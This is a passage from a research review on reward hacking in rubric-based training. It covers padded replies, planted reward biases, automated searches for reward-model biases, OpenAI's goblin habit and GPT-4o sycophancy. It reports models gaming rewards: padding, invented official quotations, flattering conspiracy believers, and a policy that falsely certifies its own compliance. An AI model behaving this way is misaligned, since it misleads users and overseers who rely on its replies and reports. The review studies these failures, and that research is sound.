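The panel also makes mistakes. On about 3,200 judgments per domain by medical and science experts, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that counts passes and failures equally. The strong verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1 in the two domains, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, and some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong verifier may have been correct. The weak verifier scored only 76.3 and 74.5, so the rise in its exploitation rate is less likely to be explained by the panel's mistakes.

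Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They had the policy write replies with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those replies became without the rubric. As this gap narrows, the policy is learning to write such replies without being given the rubric. Within each run, the gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it stopped narrowing around when the panel's score peaked.

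### Higher rubric scores, worse replies

Fixing the verifier does not fix the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel compared the trained model's replies with the original model's on 500 test prompts. Given the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

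| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges agreed on the direction of the main changes. A stronger verifier reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 with the weak verifier and about 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even the best of the four runs, science with the strong verifier, won only 37.6% of comparisons against its starting point when the judges had no rubric.

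These "rubric-free" judges did have a list. Their instructions named the five qualities in the table, and they had to pay special attention to factual correctness and rate long replies with several errors below short accurate ones. So the experiment compares a prompt-specific list with a general one. This makes the preference for the original model less surprising. It also shows that the qualities lost in training, such as brevity and correctness, have ordinary names, so noticing their loss doesn't require a new concept.

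#### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria in the 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward a reply for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Making a specific statement accounted for 49.4% of the total weight, and naming several items for another 17.9%. Criteria about avoiding something, including false statements, carried only 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group.

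After training, replies earned 42.5% of the weight on "include" criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the weight on "avoid" criteria, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. That makes sense because "consult a healthcare provider" fits at the end of almost any medical reply.

It is easier for a rubric writer to list what a reply should include than all the ways it can go wrong. For the question about the feverish baby, the writer can set down most of what a good reply needs, such as asking the baby's age, giving the temperature that matters and saying when to seek urgent care. No similar list could cover the bad replies, which might give the wrong dose of any of a dozen medicines, invent a statistic, falsely reassure the parent, or put the warning after a long discussion of thermometers.

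A rubric can cover many of these with a general criterion like "contains no medically incorrect statements", and some rubrics did. But the verifier then has to check every claim in the reply, and a reply can fail a yes-or-no criterion only once, so errors after the first don't lower the reward further. Suppose this is one of 26 equally weighted criteria, and a policy adds a page that meets four more criteria but contains the reply's first error. The policy gains 4/26 and loses 1/26, a net gain of about 0.12.

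Penalties don't always help, because some only punish leaving something out, which is equivalent to rewarding its inclusion. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), physicians adapting HealthBench for Japan deleted several penalties that only negated a positive criterion. One took off 5 points for failing to say that a neighbour should not have food or drink.

A list of things to include can reward a false answer over an honest one. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics written by language models on questions that the available evidence can't settle. In one case, a reply that asserted a preventive probability of 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest reply.

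The hidden rubric probably strengthens the incentive to write too much. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the original model's instructions, the panel gave its medical replies 0.75 of the available weight, against 0.25 without the rubric. So the model could already produce most of the listed content and mainly lacked the list. If extra material isn't penalized, a good strategy for a policy that isn't shown the rubric is to include anything the rubric might contain.

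The replies fit this account. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Across checkpoints for the same prompt, the score on "include" criteria rose with length (a correlation of 0.53), with the number of factual claims (0.44) and with the number of incorrect claims (0.20). The score was uncorrelated with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01). This suggests the replies gained errors mainly by making more claims, each about as likely to be wrong as before.

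### Does the rubric's structure cause the loss?

These are correlations, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, and they trained only one policy for each configuration. Their replication on HealthBench prompts is also of limited use. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 there, which they consider consistent with HealthBench's better balance, since 22.5% of its weight is on things to avoid. The trained model's shorter replies on those prompts, at 3,444 characters, seem a likelier explanation, because the policy had trained on the RubricHub rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings saw no rubric.

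Better evidence comes from changing the reward. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same starting model on the same medical rubrics with several versions of the reward. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model with the original, without a rubric:

| Reward | Share of rubric weight earned | Wins against original | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 22.6% | – | 2,432 |
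| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Standard plus "necessary" and "factually correct" | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on things to avoid | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Rubric combined with sentence-level precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The model trained on the standard rubric gave some strange replies. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, it answered, signed off with "Stay well!", and then continued with a note, a section of detailed information and a section of medication guidance, repeating much of the same advice.

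The third row matters most for the argument about attribute lists because Ryu and colleagues added the missing qualities to the rubric by name, and the result hardly changed. (The same additions did more on HealthBench prompts, raising the win rate from 7.1% to 18.5%.) The two new criteria each applied to the whole reply and competed with a long list of things to include. Once a reply had failed "every part is needed", making it longer brought no further penalty.

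The last reward divides the reply into sentences and measures precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and the usual rubric score, so a high value on one can't make up for a very low value on the other, and every padded sentence lowers the reward. The policy gave up about 3 points of rubric score and won most of its comparisons. This is good evidence that the lack of a penalty for excess caused much of the damage. It also shows that naming an omitted quality is not enough if the reward measures it too coarsely.

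*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a rival explanation, that the problem comes from summing the criteria. A policy can then miss the one decision that matters and make up the lost points with easy extras. Before any training, naming an extra item without analysing it raised a medical reply's reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

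To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times with each reward and scored the replies on physician-written criteria that training had not used. The original model scored 54.1, and the model trained on the ordinary sum scored 26.0. Keeping the wording of the criteria but grouping them, so that a group counted only if the reply met every criterion in it, raised the score to 34.9. Using a single judgment of the whole list raised it to 36.7. Limiting replies to about half the length raised it only to 27.1, so brevity alone did not restore the lost quality.

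How the criteria are added up therefore explains roughly a third of the loss, and what they omit could explain much of the rest. The two explanations also overlap, because a response can easily raise its summed score by adding material that no criterion penalizes.

In the same experiments, model judges sometimes disagreed sharply, which is a reason for caution about relying on them. In medicine, two judges without a rubric preferred the original model in 66% and 94% of comparisons. In science, one preferred it in 1% and the other in 90%. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model, so training on a rubric does not always make replies worse.

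*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) computed the true reward exactly instead of relying on a judge's ratings. Its models explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action by citing features such as the user's role or the tool requested. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out which features matter. The true reward combines recall (citing the features that matter) with precision (not citing others).

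A 4-billion-parameter model trained on recall alone reached a reward of 0.974, but its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.692, and it cited an average of 7.4 features instead of 6.1. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871. The fall from recall training was small and came from a single run, but training on a related verifier that also ignored needless citations did harm in all ten replication runs, by varying amounts. The task was explaining access rules, which is far from giving medical advice. Still, padding raised the reward here without a model judge, because recall doesn't penalize superfluous citations.

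### Unnamed reward through the verifier

None of these results shows that a policy found a preference people had failed to name. The policies in the strong-verifier runs mostly did what the rubrics rewarded. People have names for the qualities that declined, but particular rubrics omitted them or gave them too little weight. When the rubric is the whole reward, a policy can be rewarded for a property that no criterion mentions only if the verifier consistently favours that property. The imprecise matches are a mild case, since the verifier gives credit for mentioning a topic when the rubric asks for a particular claim about it.

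Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such preferences. They trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus of 0.5 added to the ordinary verifier's score whenever a reply had a chosen feature: certain words, a special format, blessings, or self-praise. They tried each feature on two datasets, and in six of the eight runs the policy learned to collect the bonus while its ordinary score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, a policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1.

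The policy did not learn the blessings in the instruction-following data or the special format in the medical data. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that it wrote them too rarely to discover the reward. Their bonus was also large and deliberate, so the experiment shows that policies can find such a preference but doesn't measure how often ordinary verifiers have one.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) contains a possible natural case. One policy, trained on a rubric-based reward called Rubric-ARM, began to certify its own work. It ended 133 of 541 replies to instruction-following tests with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those endings claimed that the reply complied with the instructions. The original model wrote 10 such endings and made one such claim. The trained policy also failed 63% of the constraints on capitalization. A policy trained on another rubric-based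 reward wrote 17 such endings, made only one explicit claim and failed 34% of the capitalization constraints. People are unlikely to include self-certification in a rubric, but a verifier that accepted the claims would reward them. The counts alone don't establish that this verifier did so, but researchers could check by scoring the same replies with and without the claim.

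## Preferences found in reward models that were on no list

Wang, Hao and colleagues knew which preferences to look for because they had planted them. Nobody has that advantage with an ordinary reward model. Its developers can test it for familiar faults, such as favoring length or flattery, but finding preferences that aren't on their list requires a search that doesn't depend on guessing them first.

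### An automated search

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models instead of people to guess which biases a reward model has. The search covers one topic at a time and has four steps.

1. Six open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, write replies to prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores them. A language model reads several scored replies to the same prompt and proposes properties that might explain the scores. The researchers don't tell it that it is looking for faults in a reward model, since it might then just repeat well-known ones.
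2. A second language model rewrites replies so that they gain one proposed property and otherwise change as little as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one.
3. The search keeps the properties that raise the reward most and appeal to the judge least. A language model writes variations on them, and the search tests those too. The main runs started with 64 candidates per topic and went through five rounds.
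4. Three rewriting models from different companies repeat the test on new prompts. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything they don't consider a fault.

The bias strength of a property A is the average difference it makes to the reward:

R(A) = average of [r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)],

taken over prompts x and replies y. If a cheerful sign-off raises the reward of the fever reply from 2.0 to 2.6, that pair contributes 0.6. The judge's win rate, J(A), is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with the property, with ties counting as half. A property counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5.

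Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard for reward models. It produced 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. Six of those 10 are below, with ranges across the three rewriting models:

| Topic | Added property | Change in reward | Judge's win rate | Share of ordinary replies with it |
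|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 0.02 | 0.0% |
| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | +1.10 to +1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1.6% |
| AI consciousness | Claim to "continuously learn" | +0.57 to +0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 | 10.2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.46 to +3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 | 6.0% |
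| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | +0.24 to +1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 | 33.1% |
| Unethical requests | Common mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 5.5% |

Not everyone would call all of these faults. Some readers might welcome the suggestion to seek help, although it looks odd after a one-line refusal to discuss chemtrails. The results can also depend heavily on the rewriter. For TikTok ideas, replacing short lines with long paragraphs raised the reward by 6.37 with one rewriter and 0.27 with another, and this candidate preference failed the significance test for the reward model.

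### Triple spaces

The search reached triple spaces indirectly. One of the sampled replies contained a typing error, so the language model proposed "minor spelling or typographical errors". Adding these lowered the reward by 0.40. A variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised it by 0.91 and led to triple spaces. Because the first two ideas lowered the reward, a person testing ideas by hand might well have given up on typography. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also compared five rounds of search with a single round that tested the same number of candidates. They found that five rounds did better, but ran each version only once.

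The effect of triple spaces depends strongly on the topic. They raised the reward by 2.37 when users wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed, and by 1.09 on common medical questions like the one about the baby's fever. They lowered it by 2.34 for explanations of science and by 3.68 for workplace emails. The effect was positive in 13 of the 20 topics and negative in 7. The plain average is only about +0.07, so a developer who tested spacing on an even mix of topics would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

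Adding a property to the attribute list therefore doesn't guarantee that the list captures its effect. If the developer added "spacing" and fit one weight for all prompts, that weight would be near zero and almost the whole effect would stay in the residual. To capture the effect, the weight would have to vary with the topic, as the weights in ArmoRM can. Much more ordinary properties behave similarly. Formatting a reply as a list made almost no difference on a broad mix of prompts (+0.02) but added 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

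### Invented details

Some prompts asked about events that never happened, such as whether a recent game update had secretly let PlayStation 5 and PC owners play together. For these prompts, the search found that the reward rose when a reply included an invented quotation from an official source. In one example, the original reply only declined to confirm a newspaper's correction, and the altered version added a denial from a made-up editor.

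Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy suspected a broader preference for specific but subtly false details about the event, and wrote their own description of it. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52, but the judge preferred the altered version in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2.52 corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that people would choose the version with the false details.

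The automated search had therefore found a real preference but described it too narrowly. Adding "no invented quotations" to the list would have left the broader preference in place.

### What the search might miss

To estimate how much the search overlooks, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted three preferences in a reward model: for opening with a word like "Sure", section headings and lists. They added random noise to the scores, then checked whether the search's first step proposed the planted property. It often did, even when the noise was far larger than the planted bonus. It did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled replies had the property.

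Success in heavy noise is limited reassurance, because openers, headings and lists are among the best-known preferences of reward models, and a language model may propose them with little evidence from the scores. The test supports the researchers' view that they probably haven't missed anything obvious and pervasive. It provides little evidence about whether they missed preferences as obscure as triple spaces, which appeared in none of the ordinary replies.

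### Open-ended descriptions against a fixed list

He and colleagues measured how much is lost by using a fixed list. An explanation passes their rewriting test, described earlier, only if the score moves as expected in both directions. For the fixed list, GPT-4o used an earlier method, Contrastive Explanations, to pick three attributes per pair from a predefined set. GPT-4o also wrote explanations without the set. The last column shows results for the best version of RewardExplainer, which had learned from the reward model's responses to earlier rewrites.

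| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o, free choice | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

For all three reward models, dropping the list helped more than the special training did. But the predefined attributes were broad, so a longer, more specific list might close much of the gap. Even the best explainer failed more often than it passed.

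He et al. also used RewardExplainer to look for suspicious habits that RM-Mistral rewards. They found six: padding, polished wording, restating the user's situation, drifting into related topics, decisive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty such as "80–90% confidence". Most of these are more specific versions of length, tone and confidence, which many lists already include. As with the features that IR3 found, the extra detail helps a developer decide what to penalize.

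A single broad name can also miss most of what causes a reward model to score replies wrongly. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) paired good replies with flawed ones of similar length and structure, covering 13 patterns such as fake authority and missing caveats. Eight reward models scored the good reply higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but one did so in only 21% of pairs where the flawed reply was missing caveats.

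Liu and colleagues then looked inside the models. The score is again a weighted sum, w·h, of the numbers in the reply's representation h. For each pattern on which a model did badly, they took the pairs that had fooled it and averaged the difference in h between the flawed and the good reply. This average gives a direction in the representation, and removing that direction from w stops the model from rewarding it. They compared these directions with a general "style" direction, which separates long, elaborate replies from short ones:

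| What they removed | Change in accuracy on the targeted patterns |
|---|---|
| Style direction alone | −0.8 points |
| Pattern directions without their style part | +5.3 points |
| Full pattern directions | +16.7 points |

Correcting for style would have achieved nothing on average, although the effect ranged from −15.4 to +8.6 points across the eight models. Liu and colleagues conclude that hacking involves several directions that interact. The table is weaker evidence for interaction than it looks, because when a score is a weighted sum, removing a combined direction has effects that neither part has alone, even if nothing in the model combines them. The experiment does show that one broad attribute is a poor substitute for several specific ones. It doesn't reveal a preference that nobody could name, because the patterns had names from the start.

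### Familiar styles, answer order and inherited values

Other researchers have found preferences without asking a language model to describe them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they calculated how probable each reply was under that model and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high result means the reply is more typical of that model than of the others. They then correlated these results with the scores that five reward models gave to 4,800 replies.

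The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, in either direction. Squaring the larger values suggests that resemblance to one model can account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how replies rank. Some of this may reflect quality, since a model's style will correlate with high rewards if its replies are good. Fein and colleagues did not rewrite replies to change the style alone, so their evidence is less direct than the evidence for triple spaces.

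They also found that the order of options in a question affects the reward. When they listed four possible answers in a sentence, four of the five reward models were more accurate if the correct answer came first, and the oldest model was more accurate if the correct answer came last. For Skywork-V2-8B, the gap was 24 percentage points on school mathematics and zero on another set of questions. A policy can't change the order of the user's options, but it could learn to choose the first one when it is unsure.

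In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work on two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom."

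The new study tested ten leading reward models on 54 such questions. It sorted words using a dictionary psychologists built for two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers success and ability, and communion, which covers love and friendship. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values. The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, even before training to follow instructions.

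To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between them shrank early in training and then stopped shrinking. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. That amount did not close the gap between either model and a third built on Qwen. Two reward models from another group still differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve abilities of the base model.

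Nobody could have found this difference by studying the preference data, because both reward models learned from the same data. Methods that explain people's choices, like the one from Movva and colleagues, describe what a model could learn from that data, but a reward model also contains what its base model already learned. The main limitation is that one-word answers are a narrow test. A leaning towards "Freedom" may have little effect on how a reward model scores answers to a question about a fever.

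### Whether a policy would find them

These studies measured what reward models score highly, but none trained a policy to see whether it would learn the preference. Christian and colleagues expect the leaning towards agency or communion to carry over to a policy, but their evidence is the list of top-scoring words. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy say that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because its replies may be too unlike the ones that earn the extra reward.

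For each planted preference, Wang, Hao and colleagues recorded when the policy started to exploit its bonus. They also measured how the rewarded feature was related to quality in the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation. They used an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good reply has the feature divided by the odds that a poor reply has it. A ratio of 1 means no relationship, and a ratio below 1 means that good replies are less likely than poor ones to have the feature.

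| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Special format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

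Within each task, the policy found features with higher odds ratios sooner. A likely reason is that ordinary training for quality makes features that tend to appear in good replies more common, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. There were only six runs, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

Once exploitation had begun, its speed depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. The starting model produced the special format only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features, so the format spread slowly. Its share of high-scoring replies took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and a larger bonus did not speed this up.

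By this standard, triple spaces are an unlikely exploit. Suppose a policy writes them once in a million replies and they add 1.16 points, the average in the test on political questions. With a penalty strength λ of 1/3, the optimal policy would multiply the odds by about 32, so they would still appear in only 32 replies per million. A policy that never wrote them during training would not learn even that small increase. Praise for a conspiracy believer's vigilance adds only 0.56 points on average, but it already appears in 33% of replies, and the same calculation raises that to 73%. The preference for this praise is therefore more dangerous than the one for triple spaces, though it is less surprising, and a developer who checks for flattery would have a fair chance of noticing it.

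Invented details seem a more realistic risk than triple spaces because language models already make up details without encouragement. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy speculate that rewarding such details helps explain why training can make models more convincing without making them more accurate.

Watching the policy can also reveal unlisted preferences, but only those that training has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave a language-model agent the training logs, including the replies and their total scores, without telling it about the planted bonus. It detected the exploitation in all six runs. It estimated when the exploitation began to within 16 steps in five runs and was off by 82 steps in the sixth. However, blessings and self-praise are easy to spot, and a slow drift towards one model's style would be much harder to detect.

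### How far naming goes

In defense of attribute lists, these preferences were easy to name once found, as with "triple spaces between words". Naming them also helps repair the reward models. He and colleagues added the six habits to losing replies and trained the reward models further on those pairs. On the benchmark from Liu and colleagues, RM-Mistral's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The advantage over ordinary data was 3.1 points for FsfairX and 0.4 for the Skywork model.

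But these searches can only find preferences that can be described. One language model proposes each candidate in words, and another has to understand those words well enough to rewrite a reply. The searches could therefore name every preference they found even if reward models also had preferences that can't be described.

The preference for particular models' styles comes closest to an exception. Fein and colleagues can measure how much a reply resembles the output of one Qwen model, but the measurement doesn't show which words or habits create the resemblance. They were able to remove much of the reward models' bias against expressions of uncertainty by deleting a single direction from the representation, but they don't expect such a simple fix to work for style. A developer could still add the measurement to a list and penalize the resemblance, though people couldn't check the score by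 reading the reply.

In a fairer test of whether naming is enough, researchers would add every discovered property to the attribute list, let the weights vary by topic, and measure how much more of the variation in reward between replies to the same prompt the list explains. If the unexplained variation hardly shrank, the search would have found some real preferences but missed most of what the reward model favors.

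## Traits that appeared in released models without being listed or tested for

Triple spaces raised the score of a leading reward model, but nobody has shown that a policy learned to write them. With released models, the evidence comes from the other end. Millions of people can see a new habit in the replies, but usually only the developer can check which reward, if any, favoured it. A strange habit is therefore not enough to show that training exploited a gap in a list. Each case raises four questions:

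1. Was the property on a list in use at the time, either in the reward or in the tests before release?
2. Did a reward favour it?
3. Did the trained model change accordingly?
4. Which explanation fits best: unnamed reward, scorer error or an omitted quality?

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a released model picked up an unwanted habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

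Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose instructions asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explain part of this difference, but training had also used a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same problem that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, the figure would be near 50%. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 of 21), and if the datasets are independent,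 a result at least that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

The account doesn't give the size of the difference in reward, but it could have been small. With a penalty strength λ of 1/3, as in earlier examples, a steady advantage of about a third of a point would make a rare word 2.75 times as common at the optimum, which matches the 175% rise after GPT-5.1.

#### Did the reward favour the words themselves?

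Replies with goblins in them may simply have been more playful in general. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how a trait can then spread without earning any reward. Let t measure the trait in a reply, let T be its average over the policy's replies, and let ω be a reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The new average of the trait is the old average of ω·t. Since ω averages 1, the change is

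ΔT = Cov(ω, t).

This is the simplest form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, and it resembles the rule given earlier for how the residual grows. The equation has no term for the trait's own reward. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur, for whatever reason, in the replies that training makes more likely.

Suppose half of a policy's replies are playful, and creature metaphors appear in 20% of the playful replies and 10% of the others. That is 15% overall. A training step that makes each playful reply 1.2 times as likely, and each other reply 0.8 times as likely, raises the share of replies with these metaphors to 16%. If training keeps selecting for playfulness alone, the share rises toward a limit of 20%. A reward for the metaphors themselves could make them appear in nearly every reply.

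Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible replies to each. A trait that did not affect the reward rose when it correlated positively with quality and fell when it correlated negatively. The equation also closely tracked the behavior of a language model with half a billion parameters. The researchers rewarded this model only for correct arithmetic and measured how far wrong hints swayed its answers. The experiments were small, but the equation is an identity, so it holds for models of any size.

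Researchers could use the rewriting test described earlier to check whether the goblins were rewarded directly or only appeared alongside something else that was. They would add or remove only the goblins and see whether the Nerdy reward changes. OpenAI says it unknowingly gave especially high rewards to creature metaphors. That may well be right, but the comparison it describes doesn't hold the rest of the reply fixed.

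In both cases, the goblins came from rewarding a named attribute, a playful and nerdy style that people had chosen and described in words. Dividing up the reward would have attributed the gain to "Nerdy style" and left nothing odd in the residual. Scorer error therefore fits better than unnamed reward, though not perfectly, because a goblin metaphor can be genuinely playful and, according to the account, a single one could be "harmless, even charming". Much of the trouble came from repetition across conversations. A reward that scores one reply at a time can't detect this, so variety was also an omitted quality.

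#### Goblins where no reward applied

None of the three explanations accounts for the rise in creature words outside Nerdy. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as these words became more common in Nerdy replies, they increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the instructions. For example, if Nerdy replies went from 10 goblins per thousand to 20, other replies might have gone from 0.13 to 0.26. The same network writes both kinds of reply, so a habit learned in one setting can easily appear in the other. A developer with a complete list of attributes could therefore have found nothing wrong if they checked only the rewards used for ordinary chats.

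Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, probably carried the habit further. Developers often take some of these examples from earlier models. On OpenAI's account, the reward made goblins more common in replies written during reinforcement learning, some of those replies became examples for fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made the model readier to mention goblins. The company found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

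GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the account of a loop, although the reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly, because its training started before OpenAI found the cause. The account doesn't measure the two effects separately.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant.

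### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes rate agreeable replies more highly, so the ratings probably added to the shift. OpenAI's shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the shift to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post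 reports an experiment that removes one change at a time, so these explanations rest on OpenAI's informed judgement.

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 1 point lower than a frank one, while user ratings score it 1.5 points higher. If user ratings have a quarter of the weight, flattery loses 0.375 points overall, and training discourages it. If they have half the weight, flattery gains 0.25 points, and training encourages it. The break-even weight is 40%. Two changes that each shift a quarter of the weight to user ratings would therefore pass separate tests but fail in combination, even though both rewards still score flattery as they did before.

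#### What the tests measured

Before release, OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. No test before deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

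The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The new reward came from the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well in the trial too.

Other research suggests that this was more than bad luck, because users can prefer a more sycophantic model and standard benchmarks can fail to detect the change. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 11 models and 2,405 participants that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science*. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Validating advice made participants less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but they preferred and trusted the validating assistants more. The paper also describes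 experiments in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while their scores on standard benchmarks held steady.

#### Which list was missing it?

Sycophancy was already a known concept. Sharma and colleagues had shown in 2023 that agreeing with a user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at the company were already studying related issues, such as emotional reliance, but this work had not become part of the checks before release. Those checks could have delayed the launch, but they did not cover sycophancy.

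Unnamed reward fits best of the three explanations, if "unnamed" means absent from the tests in use. A thumbs-up rates the whole response, so it can reward agreement even if nobody listed agreement as a goal. Misweighting describes the case even better, because a reward that opposed flattery was still present but counted for less. Naming sycophancy would not have fixed this by itself, since OpenAI also needed to measure it in the combined update and be willing to act on the result. OpenAI has since added such tests to its deployment process.

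### "Delve", "underscore" and human raters

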